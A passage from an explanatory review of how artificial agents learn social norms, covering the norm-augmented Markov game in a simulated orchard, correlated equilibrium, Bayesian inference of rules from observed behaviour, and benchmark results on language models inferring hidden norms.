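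People behaved more like the norm learners. In 23 pairs who played 20 rounds, players changed rows in only 14% of rounds, close to the norm model's rate and far below the best-response model's. The number of collisions fell between the two models' numbers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a best responder that repeats its last choice whenever two options tie would also stay in its row, so they cannot use the hallway game to distinguish this inertia from a norm.

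A second experiment therefore changed the layout. Forty-two pairs played ten rounds in a courtyard that they could cross directly and ten in one where they first had to walk up to an entrance. The players' rows in the second courtyard were strongly related to their rows in the first, which would not have happened if they had worked out a new plan from scratch. The best fit gave 79% of the weight to rules about where a player stood relative to the goal, 21% to rules about the entrances, and none to rules about where the players stood relative to each other. People had apparently learned something like "I go above the goal's row", which they could apply in a place they had never seen. The pairs stayed together throughout, however, so the experiment did not test whether a plan carries over to a new partner.

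### Joining a group that already has conventions

A newcomer to an established group needs to learn the rules that the others already share. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, calculated how much observation this takes. They imagine an AI system that assists surgeons. When an experienced surgeon works with an inexperienced one, they do best if both work cautiously, scoring 7 points each, and badly if both work fast, scoring 4 and 2. But neither knows at first how experienced the other is. The hospital's surgeons might find out by following a convention in which everyone begins cautiously and the experienced ones gradually speed up.

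The paper assumes that each member of such a population does about as well against any partner as the best single action would have done in hindsight, and that any two members reach an efficient outcome together. Even under these assumptions, no strategy can reliably cooperate with them unless it uses knowledge of their particular conventions.

Learning those conventions by imitation can require a very large amount of data. In one of the proofs, members begin with a handshake of k steps. Each plays a random sequence of k − 1 actions, and the partner must answer with the one correct action. A newcomer that learns by imitation can answer reliably only if that sequence appears in the recordings it studied. If there are four possible actions at each step, a handshake of 6 steps has 1,024 possible sequences and one of 11 steps has more than a million. If the newcomer answers incorrectly, the member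 stops cooperating for good. This is enforcement by the earlier definition, because the refusal targets one agent for what it did. The proof does not establish that a group without such exclusion would be equally hard to join.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose "imitate-then-commit", a strategy that needs less data. The newcomer copies a typical member only long enough to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a fixed way of playing that suits the partner, and relies on the partner to adapt. The amount of data it needs still grows exponentially, but with the length of the imitation rather than the whole relationship.

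The agents' partners have their own interests. This is unusual because, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of research on ad hoc teamwork gives all teammates a single shared reward. Such research cannot explain why an agent with its own interests would clean the river in the orchard.

### New partners in 2025 and 2026

Most current methods prepare an agent to cooperate with strangers by training it with a varied population of simulated partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in varied simulated kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. With human partners, this agent scored higher than agents trained with varied populations, and people rated it the best to cooperate with.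 Jha and colleagues say it learned "general norms", but these are habits of a neural network, and the agent holds no beliefs about what the rules are.

There may also be a simpler explanation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the standard Overcooked kitchens fail with new partners mostly because the partner leads them into situations they never met in training, and that clashing conventions matter little. Training in many kitchens would help with that problem even if agents learned nothing about cooperation. This objection applies less to Bayesian Delegation, which plans afresh in each situation. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which wide experience isn't enough and partners sometimes have to form a convention on the spot.

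Explicitly modelling the partner, as Bayesian Delegation does, helps only in some tasks. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared several learning algorithms under equal computing budgets and found that none was best overall. Methods that build a separate model of the teammate did better in Overcooked, where partners take complementary roles, but did about as well as the others in a food-gathering game and much worse in a small version of Hanabi. Wang and colleagues' kitchen tasks may therefore have favoured Bayesian Delegation.

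*Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) describes an agent that does not learn while working with a new team. It keeps a library of strategies from earlier teams and, at each moment, takes the action with the highest value under any of them, counting only the agent's own contribution to the team's reward. The agent coordinates well if the library contains a relevant strategy but can struggle otherwise.

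All these agents adapt to their partner. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that the partner may be able to adapt too, in which case always following means accepting a poor convention needlessly. Their agent trained with some partners that could use only one convention and others that could use several, and it learned to try for a better convention before giving in. With a partner committed to the worst convention, it held out for 3 to 6 steps, while most other methods gave way within 3. When some conventions had higher rewards than others, this approach lost up to 5% of the reward with rigid partners and gained 10–50% with adaptable ones.

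The agent has to repeat this probing with every partner it meets. Bayesian Delegation cooks lose what they learn even sooner, because they reset their priors as each sub-task ends. Two of them may discover that it is easiest to plate the tomato before the lettuce, but neither can use that discovery in another kitchen. Nigam's agent does carry strategies from team to team, but only those it acquired in training. To use a lesson from one partner with the next, an agent has to store it as a rule about what people in this group do, and expect a stranger to know the rule as well.

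## Adding norms to a game

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan divide an agent's beliefs about the others into two parts. The first is about what each of them wants, which can differ. The second is about a set of simple yes-or-no rules that all of them follow, so what the agent learns about the rules also applies to agents it has never met.

The model, called a norm-augmented Markov game, is an ordinary Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about norms and loses reward for breaking the ones it believes in.

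### Norms, beliefs and costs

As before, a norm ν (the Greek letter nu) maps an agent's history to 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. It takes the whole history as input because some rules have deadlines. For example, a single step does not show whether an agent has cleaned the river in the last 20 steps.

Each agent begins with a prior P(ν) for every candidate norm ν. This is the probability it gives to behaviour complying with ν at least 1 − ε of the time, across all agents and all steps. Here ε is the highest rate of violation at which a norm still holds. Three agents acting for 300 steps have 900 chances to comply, so if ε were 0.05, the norm would hold as long as they broke it no more than 45 times in total, even if one agent were responsible for all 45.

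The definition refers only to what agents do. It includes what Bicchieri calls the empirical expectation, that others follow the rule, but not the normative expectation, that others think one ought to follow it. A rule also counts as followed if nobody ever has a chance to break it. For example, if the river never gets more than 60% dirty, everyone complies with "don't move when the river is more than 60% dirty".

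The beliefs then enter the reward. Writing N for a whole set of norms and h for the history, the augmented reward of agent i is:

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) − Σ_N Pᵢ(N | h) × Σ_(ν in N) Cᵢ(ν) × ν(h)

Rᵢ is the base reward, which covers apples and the cost of acting. Cᵢ(ν) is the violation cost, the penalty in the agent's own reward function for breaking ν. The inner sum adds these costs for every norm in N that the agent has broken, and the outer sum weights each set N by the probability the agent assigns to it. Multiplying each broken norm's cost by the agent's probability that the norm holds, then adding the results, gives the same total.

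Suppose an agent can take an apple from a neighbour's ground in one action, for a base reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and the violation cost is 1.

| Belief that the norm holds | Expected violation cost | Augmented reward for taking the apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The simulated agents do not calculate this sum, because 68 candidate norms give about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets. Instead, they either comply only with norms they are nearly sure of, or draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs and comply with that set.

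The formula is unusual because the penalty for breaking a rule depends on the agent's own belief in that rule. In a more recent model, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins a simulated community that has a hidden norm. The norms in this model also sort behaviour into two classes, but the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus λω, where ω is 1 if the community publicly sanctions it and λ is the size of the penalty. The community has one true norm, and a newcomer that breaks it loses reward whether or not it has worked the norm out. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game, there is no fact about the norms beyond what the agents believe and do. An agent loses no reward for breaking a rule it gives no credence, but it does lose reward for breaking a rule it believes in, even if nobody else follows that rule.

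### Prohibitions and obligations

A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a result that those actions must not have. In the rule against taking apples on another agent's land, the action is moving to a cell of the grid, and the forbidden result is that the cell holds an apple and lies on another agent's land. An agent may therefore cross another agent's land as long as it avoids the apples. Checking whether it has broken the rule requires looking at only one step.

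An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For the cleaner's duty these are:

- **Trigger:** the river is more than 30% dirty, and the agent looks like a cleaner.
- **Goal:** the agent has cleaned the river.
- **Deadline:** 20 steps.

If the river passes 30% at step 100, a cleaner that is still eating apples at step 115 has not violated the rule. If it has not cleaned by step 120, ν returns 1. Because the trigger includes a role, all the agents can share this rule even though it requires only cleaners to act.

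The two formats are interchangeable in principle, since negating the condition turns one into the other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan kept both because some rules are more natural as bans and others as duties.

### Two modes of planning

Obligations make planning hard because an agent would have to track every duty that might arise and every deadline already running. The simulated agents avoid this by switching between two simpler problems.

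Most of the time an agent is in the reward-oriented mode, in which it pursues apples, counts the cost of breaking prohibitions and ignores obligations altogether. It chooses the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

T is the agent's model of how the world, including the other agents, will respond to its action. R is the step's reward minus prohibition costs, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in the next state. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of an apple now, and an apple thirty steps away is worth about 0.04. The agent estimates these values with real-time dynamic programming, which simulates runs of up to 20 steps from the current state instead of working through every possible state.

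An agent with such a short horizon gives little weight to apples that might grow back much later, so it is unlikely to spare a patch or clean the river for its own long-term benefit. Norms can therefore probably change its behavior more than they could change a far-sighted agent's.

When the trigger of an obligation is met, the agent switches to the obligation-oriented mode. It now gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, actions and broken prohibitions still reduce its reward, and apples add nothing until it reaches the goal. If several obligations are waiting, it handles them in the order they arose. A cleaner at the far end of the orchard keeps picking apples while the river is 29% dirty, because it does not plan for obligations that have not yet arisen. At 31% it sets off for the river, avoiding any apples on other agents' ground.

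The general formula includes a cost for violating obligations, but neither planning mode uses it. Once an agent treats an obligation as in force, its program makes the agent try to fulfill it, without ever weighing cleaning against the apples given up to do it. Agents do weigh prohibitions against apples, and will take a forbidden apple if the gain exceeds the violation cost.

### The orchard and its 68 candidate rules

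The orchard combines parts of three Melting Pot games. The river comes from Clean Up. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), pollution in that game builds up at a constant rate and the cleaning action works only at short range, so a player has to leave the apples to clean. The way apples regrow comes from Commons Harvest. In the version that *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes, a patch that players strip bare never recovers, but in the orchard recovery is unlikely but possible. The idea of owned land comes from Territory.

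Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not use Clean Up's punishment beam, which removes a player from the game for 50 steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) explains that the game's designers included the beam because punishment matters so much when people face social dilemmas.

Each agent in the orchard is a cleaner, a farmer or an egalitarian, and the three roles differ in appearance. The role names do not determine who does what, because the candidate norms include some under which farmers clean and cleaners pay, as well as the reverse. A program generated these candidates by combining features of the environment.

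| Kind | Candidate rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Don't step onto a cell that has an apple, is foreign ground, or both | 3 |
| Prohibition | Don't take an apple with fewer than a given number of apples around it, either anywhere or on foreign ground | 17 |
| Prohibition | Don't move when the river is dirtier than a given level | 7 |
| Prohibition | Don't move while facing a given direction | 4 |
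| Obligation | Clean the river when it is dirtier than a given level, if you have a given role | 21 |
| Obligation | Pay someone if you haven't for a given number of steps, if you have a given role | 15 |
| Obligation | Sanction an agent that has violated a norm | 1 |

The program kept any rule that could apply in some reachable state and was not trivially true, whether or not it was useful. For example, a group that followed "don't step onto a cell that has an apple" would get nothing to eat, and a ban on moving while facing east would help nobody.

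Many of the rules also overlap. A cleaner that cleans whenever the river is over 30% dirty also cleans whenever it is over 35% dirty. The model still treats the norms as independent, and gets the prior probability of a set by multiplying the priors of its members.

### Correlated equilibrium

A group has settled on some norms when nobody has a reason to change what they believe or do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define this state using an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. His *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) illustrates the idea with the game of chicken, which you can picture as two drivers meeting at a crossing.

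| | B gives way | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other gives way. In the third, each driver goes with probability ⅓, so they sometimes crash, and each gets an average payoff of 4⅔.

Suppose a device picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with equal probability, and shows each driver only their own instruction. If A's instruction is to go, A knows that B is giving way, so going yields 7 and giving way yields 6. If A's instruction is to give way, B is equally likely to go or give way, so giving way yields 4 on average and going yields 3.5. A therefore does best to follow either instruction, and so does B. Their average payoff is 5, more than they get by randomising separately. Aumann calls this a correlated equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain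 by departing from the instructions as long as the others follow them.

A traffic light is a familiar device of this kind. Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, argues that social norms do the same job, acting as a "choreographer" that gives each person a part to play. One of his examples is close to the orchard. Two agents want a territory worth 4, and an agent that loses a fight over it gets −5. Without a shared rule, in equilibrium each is ready to fight 80% of the time, and they average 0.4. If both follow the rule that whoever arrived first keeps the land, they never fight and average 2. The rule works because both can see who came first. Coloured ground in the orchard could likewise give a norm something visible to refer to.

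### Normative equilibrium

Agents in a norm-augmented Markov game coordinate through their beliefs about norms instead of signals from a light or other outside device. If A and B both believe that nobody takes apples from foreign ground, each can predict what the other will do and plan around it, even though they have never communicated.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call a state a subjective normative equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by changing its behaviour and each expects to comply, at least 1 − ε of the time, with the norms it believes in. The equilibrium is objective if all the agents also hold the same, or very nearly the same, beliefs about the norms. A particular set of norms is stable if those shared beliefs are concentrated on it.

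Without the requirement of shared beliefs, the definition rules out very little. Aumann shows this with a game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the players may start from different probabilities, the game has an equilibrium in which both expect to win 3. He therefore assumes a common prior, meaning that people's probabilities differ only because they have had different information. Gintis thinks his own account of norms fails where people disagree fundamentally about how their society works. In the orchard, agents that start out ignorant all give every candidate norm the same prior of 0.05, so the simulation meets the common-prior condition by design.

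Agents who only share beliefs are still tempted not to clean the river. As Aumann notes, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma always gives a player a higher reward than cooperating, whatever the device's recommendation. A normative equilibrium can include cooperation because it is an equilibrium under the augmented reward. Gintis similarly adds the assumption that people are disposed to follow a norm that requires a sacrifice, as long as the sacrifice is not too large.

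When beliefs are sufficiently concentrated on a set of norms, a designer can guarantee that the set is stable by making the violation costs high enough. This holds for the ban on moving while facing east as well as for the duty to clean, so stability is not evidence that a norm is good. The definition also does not explain how a group arrives at one equilibrium rather than another. *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995), which extends Lewis's theory of convention in the same direction, acknowledges that such accounts help explain why a convention lasts, but that explaining how it emerges requires a further theory of how groups select an equilibrium.

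### What the agents know from the start

The agents start with no rules, but they have several advantages that strangers in real life lack. Each sees the entire orchard and everything the others do. An agent with a limited view might see a cleaner eating apples and not know whether the cleaner was neglecting its duty or the river was still clean.

The agents also share one list of 68 candidate rules, which may help them most. They only have to work out which of those rules the others are following, but they can't learn any rule that isn't on the list. For example, *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a population in Clean Up whose members alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating. Taking turns is a sensible way to share the work, but the orchard's agents could never recognise it as a norm, because no rule on their list refers to whose turn it is.

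Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the model to medicine and kept its fixed list of candidate norms. Their agents picked out two real clinical protocols from a list that also held 30 control norms. This shows that the format works outside the orchard setting, but not that agents could have found the protocols without the list. In *NormGym*, the newcomer instead writes down its current idea of the norm in ordinary language. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest a similar change to their own model, in which norms would be stated in plain language and a language model would judge whether behaviour complies.

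Finally, each agent has a reasonably accurate model of how the others choose their actions. It assumes that they plan the way it does, share its liking for apples and already know the norms. The agents in the simulation do plan the same way, since they all run the same program, but the assumption that the others know the norms is false when the whole group is new.

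## Inferring the rules from what others do

When only one agent is new to a group, it can learn the norms by watching the others, who already know them. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, illustrate this with a cafeteria in a foreign country, where a customer finishes a meal and carries the tray all the way across the room to return it. A rule that people should return their trays explains this better than a personal liking for returning them, because hardly anyone enjoys it and the walk takes effort. If the customer had instead bought a second dessert, an observer would have learned nothing about rules, because liking dessert is enough to explain the purchase.

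An act is evidence of a norm when it would be surprising from someone who followed only their own desires. Norms also apply to the whole group, so observations of different people can be evidence for the same norm, whereas one person's desires reveal little about another's. If five customers return their trays, a single norm explains all five acts, while explaining them by personal taste requires assuming that five people happen to share an unusual preference.

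Tan (the Zhi-Xuan of the orchard study) and Ong asked 200 people in the US to judge two stories, one about returning a tray and one about dropping litter. In the tray story, a customer's compliance alone made people think the norm more likely to exist, while leaving the tray made them think it less likely. If an onlooker then asked for the tray to be returned, their belief in the norm rose again. It is less clear how much people attribute behaviour to norms and how much to desires. A model with only norms fit their judgements of the tray story poorly, but one with only desires fit them as well as one of the versions that combined the two.

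Participants also thought that norms change what people want, so that customers are more likely to want to return their trays where there is a rule about it. The orchard model leaves this out. Each agent values an apple at 1 and assumes that the others do too, whatever the norms are. When a neighbour avoids an apple, the learner can therefore attribute this only to a mistake or a rule, not to a dislike of apples.

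### From avoided actions to probabilities

A crude way to infer norms from behavior is to list what agents could have done but never did. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an observer that works out an agent's goal, finds other routes to it, and treats whatever the agent left out as possibly forbidden. The observer treats whatever agents do every time as possibly obligatory. The basic version assumes that agents never break norms, so a single violation permanently removes a prohibition from the list.

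Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) replaced this all-or-nothing test with odds in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. For each candidate norm, their observer compares how probable the behaviour would be under that norm with how probable it would be under no norms. They tested it on simulated agents that moved around a network of 35 points, under norms such as "never visit this point". After 20 observations, with a 1% chance of violations, about 65% of the routes that the Bayesian observer planned complied with the real norms. By then, the compliance rate for the all-or-nothing method had fallen to zero. The comparison may have favoured the Bayesian method, because it used norms from that method's own formal language.

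That comparison included visible sanctions, but the Bayesian observer could infer the rules without them. In a separate test, its compliance began at about 60% with sanctions and 55% without. Sanctions made more difference when violations were common.

This observer treated every permitted route as equally likely, however long it was. Cranefield and colleagues suggested giving shorter routes more weight, since an agent that passes up a short route for a longer one probably has a reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do this through the values their planner assigns to actions.

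### The update and its two shortcuts

At each step, an agent in the orchard updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The hard part is calculating P(a | h, N), the probability that the other agents would take the actions a after the history h if N were the group's set of norms. Strictly, that probability depends on what each of them believes the norms are, which may depend on what each thinks the others believe.

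Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid this regress by having each agent assume shared normativity, meaning that all the others know and follow one common set of norms. The learner then has to infer only that set, N, instead of a separate set of beliefs for every agent, and what it sees one agent do changes what it expects of all of them. The hunters in the Imagined We model used a similar simplification when they supposed that one mind controlled the whole team. The assumption is true for a newcomer among experienced agents. In a group of only newcomers, agents treat one another's guesses as knowledge, which is how inferred norms can become common to the group.

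The other shortcut deals with the enormous number of possible sets. The learner keeps 68 separate probabilities, one for each candidate norm, and updates each one as if that norm were the only one in force:

P(ν | h, a) ∝ P(a | h, ν) × P(ν | h)

Statisticians call this a mean-field approximation. It makes learning feasible, but the learner can no longer represent two norms as competing explanations for the same behaviour.

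The probability of each action comes from the soft-max formula that the simulated cooks used, applied to the action's value for a planner that follows ν. Breaking a norm lowers this value, so violations are less likely under the norm but still possible.

### Thirteen avoided apples

Suppose a neighbour stands beside an apple on someone else's land. Taking the apple is worth 1, going around it towards a permitted apple is worth 0.6, and a violation subtracts 1.

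| | Value of taking it | Value of going round | Probability of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The norm holds** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| **No norm holds** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The 0.65 is exp(0.6) / [exp(0.6) + exp(0)], and the 0.40 is exp(0.6) / [exp(0.6) + exp(1)]. Each time a neighbour goes round such an apple, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of about 1.6. The learner starts from a prior of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19.

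| Apples avoided in a row | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 0.96 |

An agent that uses thresholding complies with a norm once its belief reaches 0.95, so here it begins to comply after the thirteenth avoidance. With three neighbours to watch, that takes four or five avoidances from each. If one of them then takes a forbidden apple, the odds fall to about 0.6 times their previous value and the belief drops to 0.94, just below the threshold.

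Learning takes this long because the formula implies that even a neighbour who believes in the norm would take the apple 35% of the time. The simulated agents choose whichever action has the highest value, so they are much more reliable than the learner expects. If the learner used the cooks' formula with β = 3, which assumes more reliable choices, five avoidances would be enough, but a single theft would also set the learner back further.

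How much the neighbours give up by avoiding the apple also matters, though less than one might expect. If going round were worth nothing, the learner would need to see 10 avoidances to become convinced. If going round were worth as much as taking the apple, the neighbours would give up nothing, but 16 avoidances would still convince the learner.

### One learner and three experienced agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this kind of learning by adding one newcomer to a group of three experienced agents: a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian. In the main version, the experienced agents were certain of two prohibitions and three obligations. These norms included the ban on taking apples from foreign ground, the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. For all 68 candidate norms, the newcomer used the same prior and threshold as in the apple example. Each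 condition had 13 runs of 300 steps.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Agents that learn norms by trial and error, without a model of their world, can need millions of steps. But the newcomer needs more computation at each step, a list of candidate norms, and a good model of how its neighbours plan.

The researchers measured the newcomer's performance by recall, the share of the group's real norms that it accepted, and precision, the share of the norms it accepted that were real. They also varied how many norms the group followed.

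| Norms the group followed | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

When the group had five norms, the newcomer found about four of them on average. A precision of 0.32 means it also accepted roughly nine norms the group did not hold. Similar calculations give about 9 to 12 false norms in every row, so precision is lowest when the group has few real norms.

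Between step 75 and step 300, recall rose and precision fell in every row. If the newcomer's probabilities had been accurate, at least 95% of the norms it accepted would have been real. The fault therefore lies in how it interprets what it sees, and watching longer would probably not correct it.

### Where the mistakes come from

The newcomer missed one real norm in particular, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. After 300 steps, its average belief in this duty was only 0.4. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner with apples, which was hard to do in time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the newcomer often took failed attempts to pay to mean that there was no such duty. By contrast, few people who saw a debtor plainly try to pay and fail would conclude that debts don't matter.

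The false norms came partly from accidental regularities. For example, the newcomer learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents didn't hold this norm, but because they cleaned the river regularly, it never got that dirty and nobody broke the rule. The model defines a norm's probability by how often agents will comply with it, so the newcomer was right in that sense, but it was wrong about which rules were guiding the others.

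It is not obvious why its belief rose at all. If the river stays clean, no available action breaks the rule, so the others' behaviour should be almost equally likely whether or not the rule exists. The rise may come from the planner looking up to 20 steps ahead. If a filthy river would stop everyone from moving under the rule, cleaning it early has an extra benefit, so each act of cleaning would be slight evidence for the rule.

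Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A cleaner that follows the 30% version of its duty also satisfies the six versions with higher thresholds. Because the newcomer judges each norm separately, it tends to accept several of those versions.

The effect can be large, as the apple example shows. Suppose the list contains both "don't take apples from foreign ground" and "don't step onto foreign ground". A neighbour that goes round the apple complies with both, so after 13 avoidances the newcomer is 96% sure of each rule. A learner that compared all four combinations (neither rule, either one alone, or both) would be 99% sure that at least one rule holds, but only 70% sure of each. Statisticians call this explaining away, because if one rule accounts for the behaviour, there is less reason to believe the other. To tell the rules apart, the learner would wait to see whether anyone crosses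 foreign ground where there are no apples.

Some of these mistakes are harmless. Accepting the 40% version of a duty as well as the 30% version changes almost nothing about how an agent behaves, yet it counts fully against precision. Cranefield and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the observer's behaviour instead of its list of norms. A more harmful mistake would be to believe wrongly that entering foreign ground is forbidden, because the agent would then have to take longer routes and might miss apples it was free to eat.

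In their medical version of the model, Li and colleagues tried to screen out false norms by having agents test rules in practice and adjust their beliefs based on the results. After 5,000 steps, the agents' average belief was highest for the two real clinical protocols, at 0.87 and 0.80. However, the simulated clinic rewarded agents for following those two protocols and penalised violations, so the agents were no longer learning only from one another's behaviour. Li and colleagues name learning without such outside regulation as a goal for future work.

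### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym*, a 2026 test by Li and colleagues (a different team from the medical one), gives language models no list of candidate rules. A model joins a simulated café as a newcomer among 5 to 9 other agents and has 200 steps to work out the hidden norm while pursuing its own goals. The 50 norms are arbitrary. One allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and others require a queue to bend in a particular direction. The researchers then freeze the model's stated belief about the norm and test it in new episodes, both in the café and in a place the model has not seen. The model achieves joint success if it completes both its goals without breaking the norm.

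Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven language models, with joint success in 55.3% of the café tests and 51.3% of those elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% in the café. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. The best human performers on each norm averaged 88.0%, which is a poor guide to how a typical person would do. Neural networks trained on each norm by trial and error for a million steps reached 12.7% at most.

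The newcomers' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted this, but the model gave up the belief only after one of its own moves was penalised. With the numbers from the apple example, a Bayesian learner's belief would fall from 0.95 to below 0.05 after only 12 contrary acts.

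The test's design may exaggerate this weakness. A newcomer's memory held the last ten steps and up to five older ones at which it had been penalised, so its own violations stayed in memory longer than anything the others did. That cannot fully explain the 173 moves, though, because they came at about three per step, so a ten-step memory would still hold around 30 of them. People who took the test mostly reported relying on what others did, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

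Training a small open model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves helped only a little. Its joint success on norms it had not seen rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs when it watched others.

Like the newcomer in the orchard, the models also accepted too many rules. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated general instructions about the task. For example, it correctly worked out how a queue should bend, but then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of.

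Every community in *NormGym* punishes violations, so it does not measure how well these models would learn without sanctions. The 55.3% is a score for learning with a good deal of help. A violator gets a red cross that everyone can see and loses 20 points, while reaching a goal earns 10. During the learning phase, at least one agent ignores the norm so that there are violations to observe. The newcomer's instructions also explain what the red cross means.

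The data on beliefs are more relevant, since they separate what models learn from compliance from what they learn from punishment. They suggest that the same models would learn much less from a group that merely complied. This evidence is still indirect, because a model that can wait for a red cross has less reason to study compliance closely than one that will never see one. These models also have a harder task than the orchard's newcomer, which only has to choose among 68 rules that someone else wrote down.

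In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small language model join a group that discussed exam questions. The members followed an arbitrary style rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and refused to share their reasoning with anyone who broke it. A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions largely failed to learn the rule. Adding a component designed to look for norms helped. But when the members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the word "velmish", newcomers copied those too, even when the researchers penalised the copying.

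GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar test in *NormGym*. Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, and the model still scored perfectly on six of eight norms. But this test was easier because they had chosen norms that the model already followed perfectly.

Such copying counts as a mistake in both studies because the group punishes breaches of the norm but ignores departures from the habit. If a group never punishes, a newcomer can't use this difference to tell norms from habits. It can still consider how much effort a behaviour takes, since people may say "velmish" out of habit but are less likely to carry a tray across a room for no reason. This won't help it distinguish habits from norms when both take little effort.

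## From tentative compliance to agreement

A newcomer among experienced agents can learn rules that already exist. When all three agents in the orchard are new, there are no rules to learn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that such a group can still arrive at common norms if its members sometimes follow rules that they barely believe in. The process is a loop:

1. Each agent gives every candidate norm a small probability.
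2. It picks a few norms according to those probabilities and complies with them for a while.
3. The others see this and, because they assume that everyone knows the norms, take it as evidence that those norms hold.
4. Their beliefs in those norms rise, so they are more likely to comply next time, which gives the first agent evidence in turn.

The hunters in the Imagined We model converged on a sheep in a similar way.

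### Thresholding and sampling

Whether the loop can start depends on how agents act when unsure. Thresholding, with its cut-off of 0.95, suits a newcomer to an established group, because the newcomer ignores doubtful rules and its behaviour does not vary by chance. But in a group of novices, thresholding breaks the loop at step 2. Each agent's belief in every norm starts at 0.05, so nobody complies with any of them. Each agent then sees its neighbours take whatever apples they like, and becomes less confident in any norm that would have stopped them.

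Under sampling, an agent draws a set of norms at random, including each norm with a probability equal to the agent's belief in it. The agent complies with that set for a fixed number of steps as if it were certain, then draws again. It therefore occasionally tries a norm to which it assigns a probability of 0.05.

Psychologists call this probability matching. For example, someone who thinks a coin lands heads 70% of the time might guess heads 70% of the time, although always guessing heads would be right more often. Machine learning researchers call it Thompson sampling and usually use it for exploration. A program without enough data to tell which of two adverts works better shows the less promising one now and then, and learns from the clicks.

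Exploration works differently in the orchard. An agent that tries out a norm learns nothing about it from the attempt, because nobody rewards or fines the agent and its beliefs depend only on what the others do. The others do learn from watching it, but the behavior they see reflects only the result of a random draw.

At the start, an agent draws 68 × 0.05 = 3.4 norms on average, and about 3% of the time it draws none. Because the three agents draw separately, they mostly try different norms. Early on, about ten of the 68 norms have at least one agent complying with them. The probability that all three try a given norm together is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If beliefs stayed at 0.05 for 20 rounds of drawing, all three would try the same norm together in only about one run in six.

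### How much compliance it takes

If full coincidences are so rare, can a norm spread when only some agents comply? The example of a neighbour beside a forbidden apple gives a rough answer, though it is an illustration and not an experimental result.

In that example, each avoidance multiplied the observer's odds in favour of the norm by about 1.6, and each theft by about 0.6. A theft therefore counts slightly more than an avoidance, and over a long series of choices the observer's belief in the norm rises only if at least 53 in every 100 choices are avoidances.

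The simulated agents always choose the action with the highest value, so in this example an agent that has drawn the norm always goes round and one that has not drawn it always takes the apple. Slightly more than half of the observed choices must therefore come from compliers. The exact share depends on the value of going round, and is 38% if that value is zero and 62% if it equals the value of taking the apple.

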